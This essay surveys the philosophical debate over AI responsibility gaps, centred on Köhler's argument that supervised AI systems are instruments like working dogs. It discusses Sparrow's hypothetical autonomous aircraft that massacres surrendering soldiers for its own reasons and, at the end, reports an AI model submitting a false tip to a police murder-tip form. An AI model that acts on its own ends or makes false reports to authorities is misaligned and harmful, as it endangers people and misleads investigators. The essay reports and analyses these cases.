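# Sebastian Köhler's "Instrumental Robots" and the AI responsibility gap

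## Learning machines and a robot war crime: the argument that nobody is responsible

Sebastian Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, argues that when an AI system works under human supervision, the people who make and use it can be morally responsible for the harm it does, much as people can be responsible for the harm that a horse or a guard dog does in their service. He mainly argues against the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who holds that in such cases the human and the machine act together. He also answers an older argument that nobody is responsible for some of the harm machines do. Andreas Matthias made this argument about machines that learn in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow made it about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

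Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone seemingly ought to be morally responsible but nobody is. Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist, or a diagnostic program misdiagnoses a healthy patient with cancer. The victim wants someone to blame, or at least someone who owes her an explanation, but everyone involved can reply that the machine made the decision and that they had no way of foreseeing it.

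### What moral responsibility requires

A person is morally responsible for a harm if it is fair to blame them for it or ask them to answer for it. Causing the harm is not enough. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann imagine a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, breaks a tube of toxin and so kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths but is not morally responsible for them, as she would be if, for example, she had dropped the tube on purpose. Legal liability is a separate question, which Köhler sets aside, while Matthias mostly treats law and morality together.

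*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lays out the two conditions philosophers usually give for moral responsibility. The control condition requires that the person acted with enough freedom or control. The epistemic condition concerns what the person was aware of, and is called the foresight condition when it applies to consequences. For example, John presses a button on the wall of a gym, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. John acted freely but didn't know he was starting the treadmill, so he seems to have an excuse. He loses it if his ignorance is his own fault, for instance because he never read the warning sign above the button. Philosophers therefore commonly ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, not only whether the person foresaw it.

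Some agents can never meet the standard. Normal adults have the capacities that responsibility requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that animals and very young children are generally thought to lack them. Köhler calls agents with these capacities moral agents and those without them minimal agents. A dog is a minimal agent because it pursues goals, but nobody can reasonably expect it to answer for them.

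Köhler classes present AI systems with the dog, as agents but not moral agents. He grants that they are agents on the basis of functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role in a system, whether the system is made of neurons or silicon. On this view, an agent needs states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how things should be, and a capacity to act when the two do not match. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, plausibly has all three, since it tracks the board, aims to win and picks moves that lead to a win. Köhler admits that these requirements are easy to meet. Like most writers on the subject, he assumes without argument that such systems are not moral agents. He adds that the puzzle would hardly be interesting otherwise, because we could then think about an AI system's responsibility exactly as we think about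 an adult's.

### The Mars vehicle and the elevator

Matthias starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. Responsibility passes to the operator with the operating manual, which explains what the device will do and so puts the operator in control of it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nothing in the normal use of candles prepares anyone for an explosion.

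This practice rests on the principle that responsibility requires control. Matthias takes control to mean knowing the particular facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives in the light of them, so his notion of control already includes the foresight condition. This is why he moves so easily from "could not predict" to "could not control".

Matthias's first case is a vehicle on Mars. In the simple version, a technician steers it from Earth, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias treats this as an accident for which nobody is to blame. In the second version, the vehicle learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a video image of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. When it later records a similar image, it uses the estimate to decide whether to go round. It again falls into a hole.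 The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle's decision depended on data it gathered on Mars, long after the programmer's work was done.

In the second case, an elevator system in an office tower uses neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to cut waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer points out that the system had by then changed its own parameters to suit the traffic in the building. Even if a mathematician could prove that the algorithm will eventually settle on the best overall performance, nobody could have used that proof to predict what the elevator would do that afternoon. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer cannot justly be blamed for this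 particular failure, because it could neither predict nor prevent it.

Matthias generalises from these cases with a short history of programming, in which the programmer gradually loses control. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every instruction and can inspect and correct any of them, so every error is the programmer's own. An expert system draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. Its programmer no longer fixes the order in which the machine works through them, but can still read and change each rule. A neural network has no such rules. It stores what it has learned across a large table of numerical weights, and its designer has to infer what it has learned by running test cases.

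Reinforcement learning weakens even that check, because the system keeps learning after delivery and its weights soon differ from those the designer tested. It also makes errors unavoidable, because the system learns by trial and error. Genetic programming, which produces software through simulated evolution, puts a layer of machine-made code between the designer and the product. Finally, a machine that moves on its own may go wrong where its maker cannot see it, or its maker may learn of the fault too late to intervene.

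Part of the lost control goes to the machine and the rest to its environment. For example, if a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, a good elevator system learns to keep idle cars there and unlearns this afterwards, so the building's users shape the system's behaviour more than the manufacturer does. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a growing class of actions that nobody controls enough to be responsible for.

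The history is a convincing account of who controls a machine's particular outputs, but it less clearly settles who is responsible. The manufacturer still decides whether to sell a learning elevator and what to tell the buyer about it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer who failed to advertise the dangers might be responsible for selling the elevator, but he sets this aside as a different point.

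Lauwaert and Oimann go further and reject the requirement, which they find in both Matthias and Sparrow, that a person must control a course of events after setting it going. Their counterexample is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver controls nothing during the seizure, but Lauwaert and Oimann still hold the driver responsible, because the driver knew of the risk and chose to drive. They allow that a gap may remain where the consequences were unforeseeable.

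*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's reasoning to AI agents and concludes that an agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible, because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what it does. But complete control is a lot to require for responsibility, since drivers on a wet road lack it and can still be responsible for a crash.

The examples are also open to doubt. Da Silva's survey of the debate, *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility we can assign under the leading theories and the responsibility that, by robust intuition, somebody should bear. A storm that wrecks a house after everyone took reasonable precautions leaves no gap, since nobody seriously thinks that somebody must be to blame. (*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept is defective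 and proposes two narrower ones, one epistemic and one about control.) By Da Silva's definition, a vehicle in a Martian hole is a weak example, because the loss is expensive but has no victim, and we can accept that nobody is to blame. The argument needs a harm for which that is hard to accept.

### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow describes a case in which an aircraft directed by an advanced AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the machine knew the situation and had reasons for what it did. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wanted to frighten the soldiers looking on, test its weapons, or even avenge other robots. If a human pilot had done the same, prosecutors would charge the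 pilot with a war crime.

Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that the least we owe an enemy is that somebody should answer for the decision to kill him; otherwise we treat him like vermin. His relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. Prosecutors also cannot pursue war crimes if nobody can say who committed them. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war and that not every accident makes it unjust, but he objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to find anyone responsible. He concludes that no army may use such weapons, whereas Matthias thinks we cannot do without learning machines.

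Sparrow considers three candidates. The most obvious is the programmer, who would be responsible if careless design caused the massacre. But the makers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it anyway is responsible. More importantly, an autonomous system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow says that blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The comparison is weaker than it looks. We excuse the parents partly because the grown child is a moral agent and can take the blame, which Sparrow will deny of the machine.

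The next candidate for responsibility is the commanding officer. Armies prefer this answer, and long-range artillery provides a precedent. An officer who orders a shot accepts the risk that the shell will land off target, and is responsible for the people it kills. Sparrow agrees that the same would hold for autonomous weapons if autonomy meant only that nobody can always predict what a weapon will do. But in that case weapons would become less dependable as they became more autonomous, whereas their builders expect them to pick out targets more reliably than a dumb bomb does. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons are distinguished by a capacity to choose, so that an officer's orders influence what they do without determining it. If the machines "are really choosing their own targets", he argues, it is no longer fair to blame the officer for the deaths.

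The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. On Sparrow's account, being morally responsible means being an appropriate target of blame and therefore of punishment, and punishment must make the offender suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us as human suffering does. If we then found it innocent, we would feel that we had wronged it and owed it something. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever reach this point. If they did, they would be moral persons, and sending them to war in place of humans would still risk deaths that matter morally.

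The weapon he describes is thus too autonomous for its commander to be responsible, but not enough of a moral agent to be responsible itself. He compares this position with that of child soldiers. An army that uses the weapon must either accept that nobody is responsible for the deaths or punish an officer for a decision the officer did not control.

### Two versions of the argument, and the premise in dispute

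Matthias and Sparrow both speak of lost control, but they argue differently. For Matthias, the manufacturer of the elevator is not responsible because nobody could have predicted or averted what the elevator did. Sparrow thinks that this alone would leave the officer responsible, as with the artillery shell, and that the problem arises only when a machine really chooses. So a critic who shows that people are responsible for the risks they knowingly run has a reply to Matthias, but Sparrow already accepts this point. Against Sparrow, the critic must also show either that the machine's choice does not stop the officer from being responsible for the result, or that the machines in question do not choose in his sense.

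Sparrow uses "autonomous" in a demanding sense, in which a fully autonomous agent acts for ends that it has in some way chosen for itself. He takes no position on how far any existing or future weapon fits this description, and he admits that the sense in which such a weapon "could" attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious". Köhler uses the word in a much weaker sense, for a system that does its task more or less without human intervention.

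Köhler's thesis covers only systems that a human being supervises, so even if it is entirely correct, it doesn't address some of Matthias's and Sparrow's cases. Matthias holds that in more and more settings no human can supervise the machine, or none can at an acceptable cost. His example is a computer that runs sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building and handles too many variables too fast for a person to supervise. Sparrow grants that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid his dilemma for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat speeds up and enemies attack the radio links.

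For the cases he does cover, Köhler needs a relation between people and the harm that holds even though the machine is an agent. He can still accept that responsibility requires control. The argument he answers runs as follows, and he rejects its seventh step.

1. An AI system has done harm for which it seems that someone ought to be morally responsible.
2. The system is an agent and acts with some autonomy. (Köhler grants this.)
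3. Only moral agents can be morally responsible.
4. The system is not a moral agent. (Köhler grants this too.)
5. So, from 3 and 4, the system is not responsible.
6. A human being is responsible for the harm only if he or she stands in the right relation to it, which takes control over the outcome and the ability to foresee it.
7. The system's agency removes every relation that could make a human being responsible. (Köhler denies this.)
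8. So, from 6 and 7, no human being is responsible.
9. So, from 1, 5 and 8, there is a responsibility gap.

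## A supervised self-driving car: do the human and the machine act together?

The gap argument rests on the assumption that a machine's agency keeps people from being responsible for the harm it does. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) replies that this depends on the kind of agent the machine is. Like Sparrow, he thinks that unpredictability alone does not create a responsibility gap. In his view, a gap could arise only if the machine acted independently of the people around it, and he denies that today's automated cars and military robots do.

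He has two accidents from 2016 in mind. In February, one of Google's test cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. In May, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode collided with a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their cars.

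### Four kinds of agency

Nyholm ranks agents by what they can do, usually within some limited domain. Basic agency means pursuing goals based on representations of one's surroundings. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. Principled agency adds rules, as when a footballer tries to score without breaking the rules of the game. Supervised agency adds an authority, such as a referee, who watches the agent and can stop it or take over, and the agent has to give way. Responsible agency, the highest kind, requires the ability to understand criticism of one's conduct and respond by defending or changing it.

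Nyholm places the automated car at the supervised level. It uses its sensors and an internal model of the road to reach a destination, follows traffic rules, and defers to people who can take over or alter it. But it cannot discuss its reasons for braking. A military robot belongs at the same level, because officers set its goals and will stop using it, or have engineers change it, if it performs badly. Nyholm compares the car to a small child, who also pursues goals, follows rules and defers to an authority, though in many more areas of life.

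Nyholm uses "supervision" broadly, to cover both a passenger who is watching the road and engineers who review the car's performance and send out new software. The passenger may be able to stop the car before it hits someone, while the engineers can only prevent later crashes.

### From supervision to collaboration

Supervision alone does not make an agent a collaborator. Nyholm compares a child who plays with toys while its parents keep an eye on it with a child who rakes leaves because a parent told it to, while the parent watches to see that it does the job properly. He says that the first child acts on its own, while the second acts together with the parent because the parent set the goal, even if the child does most of the raking.

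The car resembles the child with the rake. Its owner decides to go to the grocery store, and designers and lawmakers decide how safely it must drive. Nyholm infers that the car collaborates with these people, and that a military robot collaborates with its officers and engineers. We should therefore work out who is responsible by using theories of responsibility for things that agents do together, especially hierarchical theories, in which some partners work under the authority of others.

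Köhler supports this with three cases. In Adult/Child, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would start giving orders if necessary. In Driver, a person travels in a car on autopilot, supervises the driving, and would take over or give the car new instructions if necessary. In Company, the car's makers monitor its performance and regularly update it so that it drives as they think it should.

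Nyholm holds that the adult, the driver and the maker are responsible. In each case, the partner that performs most of the task cannot be responsible, but the one supervising it can. Köhler agrees that all three are responsible and disputes only the explanation of why.

The verdict on Driver can be disputed. Nyholm discusses the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who argue that accidents with automated cars will be so rare that we cannot fairly expect users to stay alert enough to intervene in time. They would instead make all users share responsibility for the risk, through a tax or compulsory insurance. This worry doesn't arise in Driver, because the case stipulates that the human is supervising and would take over if needed, but a real user may have stopped watching the road long before an accident.

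### Köhler's objection

Two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not going for a walk together. Köhler says that on all accounts of the difference, people who act together have a shared intention, meaning that they intend that *they* do the thing. The accounts differ on what a shared intention is, and two prominent ones exclude machines from the start.

According to Margaret Gilbert, people who share an intention commit themselves to one another, so each owes the others certain actions and is entitled to theirs. If Ben wanders off halfway through a walk with Anna, she can complain. Gilbert does not think these obligations are moral, but Köhler argues that they are similar enough to moral obligations that only a moral agent could have them. This rules out the car and seems to rule out the child in the bank too.

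John Searle holds that each participant in a joint action must have a "we-intention", an intention of the form "we intend to go for a walk". He takes we-intentions to be a basic biological phenomenon that cannot be reduced to ordinary individual intentions. A car has no biology, so on this view it cannot have we-intentions. Köhler adds that even if we dropped the biological requirement, we-intentions would remain unanalysable, so we would have no informative test for whether a car had one.

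Michael Bratman's account gives Nyholm his best chance, because it builds shared intentions out of ordinary ones. On this account, Anna and Ben share an intention to go to New York if they meet three conditions:

1. Anna intends that they go to New York, and so does Ben.
2. Each of them intends that they go there because of both these intentions, and in a way that follows both, with subplans that mesh.
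3. Both of them know all this, and know that the other knows it.

Subplans mesh if there is some way of carrying them all out together. In one of Bratman's examples, two people each intend that they go to New York together, but one plans to force the other into the back of a car. They meet the first condition, but this is hardly a joint trip.

Köhler applies the conditions to Driver. The first holds only if the passenger and the car each intend that the two of them drive home, and nothing in the case requires this. The car can do everything we want from it if it intends only to drive to a certain address and the passenger intends to use it to get home. The other two conditions build on the first, so they fail too. Köhler expects the same of most AI systems in the near future, because people want a service from them, and a machine can provide a service without a joint plan. He leaves open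 whether someone could build a machine that meets all three conditions.

Nyholm could object that Bratman's account describes cooperation between equals, whereas the car works under command. Köhler replies with Scott Shapiro's extension of the account to shared activities in which one participant has authority over another. The superior intends that the subordinate adopt the superior's orders as subplans and revise any other subplans to fit them. The subordinate intends to do so, and both know this.

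The extension changes only how the plans come to mesh, with a subordinate adjusting to the superior instead of equals adjusting to each other. The activity must still be shared in Bratman's sense, so the first condition remains, which Driver need not meet. Shapiro prefers a weaker theory, in which the participants only have to accept a shared plan, but Köhler points out that the passenger and the car need not accept a shared plan either.

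### Does Nyholm need a shared intention?

Köhler concludes that supervised agency is not enough for acting together. Nyholm already agrees with this, since the child with the toys is supervised and acts alone. Nyholm claims that supervision is enough when the supervisor also sets the goal. But Driver counts against this claim too, because the passenger chooses the destination as well as watching the road. So Köhler's objection needs rewording but still holds.

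A more promising defence is that Nyholm means something weaker by "collaboration". His test depends on who set the goal and who supervises, so a car can pass it regardless of what it intends. Nyholm does not seem to have published a direct reply to Köhler, so this defence draws on the 2017 paper and later work by others.

Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, describe a weak sense of this kind. When a human and a machine share an overall goal that the human has defined, they call it "collaboration" if people have anticipated everything the machine might do, and "cooperation" if they have not, as with a car that learns. In their view, both are weak forms of partnership, distinct from the social partnership we have with other people, which requires a partner we could treat as an end in itself and not merely as a tool. They also suggest that roboticists tend to follow Bratman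 because his conditions can be modelled as an exchange of information, whereas theories like Gilbert's and Searle's seem to require conscious agents.

It is hard to tell whether Nyholm means the weak sense. He defines collaborative agency as "doing things together with somebody else" and cites Gilbert there, which suggests the strict sense. In his version of the bank robbery, the adult supervises "the duo's activities", as a fellow robber would. (Köhler misquotes this as "the child's activities", which makes the adult sound more like someone using the child.) On the other hand, the parent in the garden does no raking, and Nyholm doesn't ask whether parent and child each intend that they rake the leaves together.

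The weak sense would let us keep the word "collaboration" but little of the explanation that goes with it. In theories of shared responsibility, the lookout is to blame for a robbery along with the people who went inside, typically because they all shared a plan. If the driver and the car have no such plan, we cannot simply apply these theories to them. The driver's responsibility then has to rest on having set the goal, watching the car and being able to intervene. We can state these facts about the driver's relation to the car without calling the car a partner.

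To find the responsible person, Nyholm proposes asking who supervises and controls the car, who can start it, stop it or take over, whose preferences about driving style it follows, who can better observe it on the road, and who understands, at least in broad terms, how it works. Köhler similarly remarks that we would ask exactly these questions if something had gone wrong with an instrument. Most of them would make sense after an accident with a crane. They would also make sense after one involving a foreman and a crew, who do work together, so the questions alone don't decide between the two accounts. But because they suit instruments too, Nyholm's practical advice could be sound even if cars don't collaborate with anyone.

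### Several people and one car

Nyholm's questions can also have several answers. He notices this in a variant of Company where the traveller owns the car but does not work for its maker. The owner decides where to go and the maker decides how the car gets there, so on his view the car collaborates with both. He says it is very difficult to tell which of them is more responsible, and doesn't try to settle the question.

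In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, de Jong (2019) argues that this leaves room for responsibility gaps. Suppose one person can stop the car, another can update it, a third is best placed to observe it, and it drives according to the preferences of a fourth. Nyholm gives no rule for weighing these roles against each other. If the car crashes on the way to the grocery store, should we blame the owner, who chose the destination, or the people behind the navigation software? They have different aims and don't belong to one team or chain of command, so we cannot plausibly treat them as jointly responsible for the crash.

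We might divide the blame among those involved. De Jong doubts this will work, and draws on John Danaher's idea of a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody is a fitting target. Small portions of blame may not add up to an amount that seems to fit the harm. Tracing who contributed what may also be impossible in practice, because many separate firms and groups develop the parts and the software.

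The difficulty of tracing contributions is serious for victims. It means we may never find out who is responsible, but it doesn't show that nobody is. The worry about the total is harder to answer, though it assumes that a harm comes with a fixed amount of blame to divide. That is doubtful, since a robber with an accomplice is not half as guilty as one who acts alone. The problem also isn't unique to Nyholm's view. If the owner and the maker each use the car for their own purposes without collaborating with it, we still have to decide how much each of them must answer for.

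In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) go much further than Nyholm. They argue that agency belongs to networks of people, devices and institutions and emerges from the relations among them, so we cannot assign responsibility to separate actors, human or digital. They cite neither Nyholm nor Köhler, and their account does not use the philosophers' idea of shared intentions.

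Kropp and Renner's example is Noah, a composite of cases from child psychiatry. He learned to wash his hands during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the habit became a compulsion over the following years. His therapists offer him a wristband that measures skin conductance and heart rate variability and gently signals him when his stress rises, so he can use techniques from therapy before the urge takes over. The wristband may adjust its own thresholds as it learns. Kropp and Renner say that Noah, the wristband and the therapists form a "co-agency". The therapists understand little of how the device processes its data, and the device cannot detect its own malfunctions. The family may also start avoiding whatever sets off the signal, which would make Noah's anxiety worse.

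This describes well how a harm might come about without any one person causing it. It is less helpful if the wristband is badly calibrated and Noah gets worse, because his parents will want to know who should have checked it. Kropp and Renner recognise the danger that therapists, technicians and families will each assume that someone else is taking responsibility. They respond with seven guidelines. Among other things, designers should keep such systems open to revision, the systems' data processing should be continually validated, and users should remain able to make decisions without them. Kropp and Renner do not try to settle how to organise responsibility, but they insist that technology cannot change itself and that responsibility cannot readily pass to its AI components, noting that someone other than the AI authorised its use.

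## A trained attack dog: responsibility for using an agent as an instrument

If a supervised car is not its passenger's partner, something else must explain why the passenger or the maker can be responsible when it hits someone. Köhler's explanation is that they use the car as an instrument, and we already know how people come to be responsible for the harm their instruments do. Suppose someone pursues a goal with a machine whose behaviour is partly random, and so puts an innocent person at severe risk. If the harm comes about, the user is responsible for it despite the randomness, because they chose to run the machine.

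Some instruments are animals. People travel on horses, plough with cattle, keep cats to control pests and train dogs to find drugs or guard property. Unlike hammers, these animals pursue goals and make choices, but we still blame the people who use them carelessly.

1. Norms about care, control and information determine when people are responsible for harm done by the instruments they make, sell or use.
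2. These norms already cover animals, which are minimal agents capable of supervised agency.
3. Supervised AI systems are also minimal agents, and they do not differ from animals in any way that matters for responsibility.
4. So the people who make and use supervised AI systems can be responsible for the harm these systems do, on the same grounds.

If this is right, the assumption behind the gap argument, that a machine's agency removes every relation that could make a human responsible, is false. Few people will dispute what Köhler says about tools and animals, so his argument depends mainly on how much a supervised AI system resembles a working animal.

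### What trainers and handlers must do

Köhler's most detailed example is the attack dog, which police forces and armies use to subdue suspects and guard places. He gives examples of norms for those who breed, train and sell working animals and for those who use them, but he doesn't offer a complete theory. His list for AI is shorter and ends with "and so on", so the entries in italics are counterparts he leaves to the reader to supply.

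| Who | With a dog | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer or seller; designer | Train it well enough for the job | Train it well enough for the job |
| | Give the handler reasonable control over it | Ensure reasonable control over its behaviour |
| | If it could be dangerous, train it in a way that lowers the risk | Install safety measures against harm one can expect |
| | Tell handlers about the risks and make sure they know how to work with it | *Tell users about the risks and make sure they know how to operate it* |
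| | Check, within reason, that all these conditions hold | Check, within reason, that all these conditions hold |
| Handler; user | Make sure it does not harm bystanders | Do one's best to make sure it does not harm bystanders |
| | Never use it to cause unnecessary harm, for instance by ordering it to attack innocent people | Never use it to cause unnecessary harm |
| | Know the risks of the task and make sure the dog has the training for it | *Know the risks of the task and make sure the system is fit for it* |
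| | Do not treat it in ways that make it more dangerous | Do not modify it in ways that make it more dangerous |

A trainer who breaks these norms is responsible if something then goes wrong. A handler who could reasonably foresee a risk is also responsible if the risk was too high or the possible harm too great. It is harder to say how much risk is too much, and how much control is reasonable, for AI than for dogs, which people have trained for a very long time. The norms therefore often can't yet settle who is responsible for an accident involving AI. Köhler leaves the questions of risk and control to further research by philosophers and computer scientists.

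Köhler thinks the norms should be stricter for AI than for dogs. Designers have much more control over how an AI system is built and behaves than trainers have over a dog, and users have more control than handlers and can better assess the risks. This is less obvious for a system that learns, since, as Matthias pointed out, its designers may have to test it to find out what it has learned. A police officer who has worked with the same dog for years may well predict its behavior better than a company can predict that of its newest model. But a designer can decide what the system has access to, record everything it does and switch it off remotely. Strict norms about limits and monitoring therefore seem fair even when prediction is difficult.

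### A five per cent risk, a dog and a mechanic

Köhler thinks the norms for using dogs come from general considerations that apply to any instrument, namely how much control people have over it, how risky its use is and how bad the outcome might be. He compares using a dog with using an indeterministic machine to reach the same goal, each with a five per cent chance of harming an innocent bystander, to show that agency itself adds nothing to these considerations. He sees no moral difference between the two that could matter for responsibility, and he thinks the same holds for supervised AI because he takes its agency to be like the dog's. He says he lacks the space to argue for this and relies on the example.

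The comparison is convincing about the dog. But suppose we replace the dog with a hired security guard who also has a five per cent chance of hurting a bystander. If the guard shoots someone without reason, we blame mainly the guard. Two people can therefore give equally risky orders without being equally responsible for the harm, so Köhler needs a reason to treat the machine like the dog rather than the guard.

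In *Responsible AI?* (2020), a post for his university's blog, Köhler distinguishes strongly autonomous agents, which can choose their own goals as well as the means to them, from weakly autonomous agents, which choose only the means to goals set by someone else. In one example, Smith hires Jones to do the yearly maintenance on his car, but Jones doesn't do it and a fault goes unnoticed. Jones is responsible and Smith is not, because Jones is strongly autonomous and responsibility can pass to him. In another, Jackson orders a dog to destroy his neighbour's expensive furniture and merely watches. The dog decides how to tear into the sofa, but Jackson set the task, so Köhler holds him responsible even though he did not control how the dog carried it out. Köhler says machines are weakly autonomous in the same way.

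Jackson is unusually easy to blame because he wants the furniture destroyed, whereas people who deploy a driverless car don't want it to hit anyone. A closer parallel is a guard dog that bites a child who has climbed the fence to fetch a ball. Its owner set the goal of guarding the garden, but that alone doesn't make the owner responsible for the bite. We would want to know whether the fence was high enough, whether there was a warning sign and whether the dog had bitten anyone before. These questions concern the norms of care, which the paper includes but the blog post doesn't.

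The ability to choose goals probably isn't what makes Jones different from the dog either, since a dog can abandon its task to chase a rabbit. Köhler grants that the child in the bank robbery has goals of its own, besides those the adult gives it, and that the adult therefore controls the child less than a driver controls an automated car. He still holds the adult responsible, because the adult uses the child as an instrument. Responsibility seems to pass to Jones because he is a moral agent who took on a job and can answer for neglecting it, which neither the dog nor the child can do. This explanation makes Köhler's verdicts consistent, but Sparrow thinks that an agent can be independent enough to free others of responsibility without being able to bear any itself.

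### Child soldiers

Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers. Children can make many decisions, but they don't fully understand the moral side of what they do, so they are not fit targets for punishment. Yet he says they have enough autonomy, though limited, that the people who send them into battle do not control them. He holds that when child armies, such as those that fought in Angola and Liberia, kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths.

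Sparrow accepts that a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. But the child, unlike the bomb, might choose to do something else. He therefore places children, and perhaps future weapons, between tools and moral agents, in a range with blurred edges. We tend to treat anything in this range as either a tool or a moral agent, and he finds neither satisfactory for children.

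Köhler doesn't discuss child soldiers, but he would presumably treat them like the child in the bank. That verdict is easier to accept than Sparrow's. A commander who gives rifles to ten-year-olds and sends them into a village seems more to blame for the dead villagers than one who sends trained adults, since everyone knows what frightened children with rifles may do. The norms for attack dogs explain this well, because the commander chose an agent unfit for the task, gave it a weapon and accepted a terrible risk.

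Sparrow could grant that the commander is responsible for sending the children and still deny that the commander is responsible for each decision to kill. He thinks we owe an enemy someone who can answer for the decision to take his life, and a child may have made that decision for reasons the commander never had. To defend this, Sparrow must show why the commander is not responsible for a death when the choice to kill was made by someone who cannot answer for it. The commander's lack of control over the choice is not enough, because Jackson doesn't control which cushion the dog tears up first. Köhler must show that the user is responsible even when the agent acts for a purpose of its own, as when a child soldier shoots a prisoner out of revenge. He can partly show this by appealing to responsibility for risk, since a commander can foresee that armed children will sometimes act out of revenge.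 That explains why the commander is to blame for the death, though not in the same way as someone who ordered it.

So Köhler has a partial answer to Sparrow. In the blog post he mostly denies that the problem arises, arguing that machines get their tasks from people. Sparrow would have agreed about the machines of 2007. He wrote that children are much more autonomous than any existing robot, and that existing weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The two disagree about machines with ends of their own, and here Köhler relies on his verdict about the child in the bank, which he calls plausible but hardly defends.

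### The case against comparing robots with animals

Other critics think that robots are too unlike animals for the comparison to help. In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that the analogy misleads us about the moral status of humanoid robots, about legal liability, and about how our treatment of robots affects our treatment of each other. They accept that robots and animals have much in common. *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*, a summary by Johnson's research group ViSmedia, lists some similarities: both can be trained, can help or harm people, and can win their affection. But unlike robots, animals are alive and suffer.

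Suffering matters greatly to what we owe a robot, but it has little bearing on who is to blame when a robot hurts someone. Johnson and Verdicchio's argument about liability, which John Danaher quotes at length in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), is closer to Köhler's subject. They point out that people create every part of a robot, fully understand its circuits and write its software, and that even a machine that learns depends on human designers and trainers, whereas an animal's owner can only train a creature that nature has supplied. They agree that manufacturers should be liable for what robots do, but simply because robots are "manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability".

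Danaher doubts most of this. Domesticated animals are partly artificial, since people have bred them selectively for many generations. Large teams build robots from existing parts, so perhaps nobody understands a whole robot, and some of the software is opaque even to experts. Knowing how something is built also doesn't make us responsible for what it does. Biologists have mapped the genome and neural circuitry of the worm *C. elegans*, but nobody blames them for its behavior.

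His most original reply concerns control. The neuroscientist José Delgado once put electrodes in a bull's brain and stopped it in mid-charge with a radio transmitter. We could require dog owners to do something similar, and Danaher suggests that the main reason we don't is that it would be cruel. How much control we demand of owners therefore depends partly on the moral status of their animals. Köhler could use this as a further argument for stricter norms, although he doesn't. If current AI systems have no interests that matter morally, as he thinks likely, fitting them with an off switch isn't cruel, so makers can't cite cruelty as a reason to leave it out.

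Much of what Johnson and Verdicchio say is compatible with Köhler's view. He too thinks that makers of AI have more control than trainers of dogs, and he derives the norms for both from the norms for instruments in general. He needs the dog only to show that an instrument can be an agent without freeing its user of responsibility. Danaher makes the same point about the law. Owners already answer for animals that act autonomously, so makers need not escape liability just because their robots do too. When a horse breaks loose and wrecks a farmers' market, the owner may be liable for failing to take proper care, or in some legal systems without any fault at all. But liability without fault is weak evidence for Köhler's view, because a person can owe compensation without deserving blame.

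People have also used the comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. The philosopher John Sullins drew an analogy between dogs and machines in a paper on when a robot is a moral agent. Balogh (2019) disputes it in *Probing Networked Agency*, arguing against the idea that autonomous robots can themselves be responsible. Köhler's comparison doesn't support that idea, since we don't hold dogs morally responsible.

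### A false tip in Philadelphia

A recent incident shows what the norms require when the user of an AI system is also its maker. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed that it might have information about a case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators.

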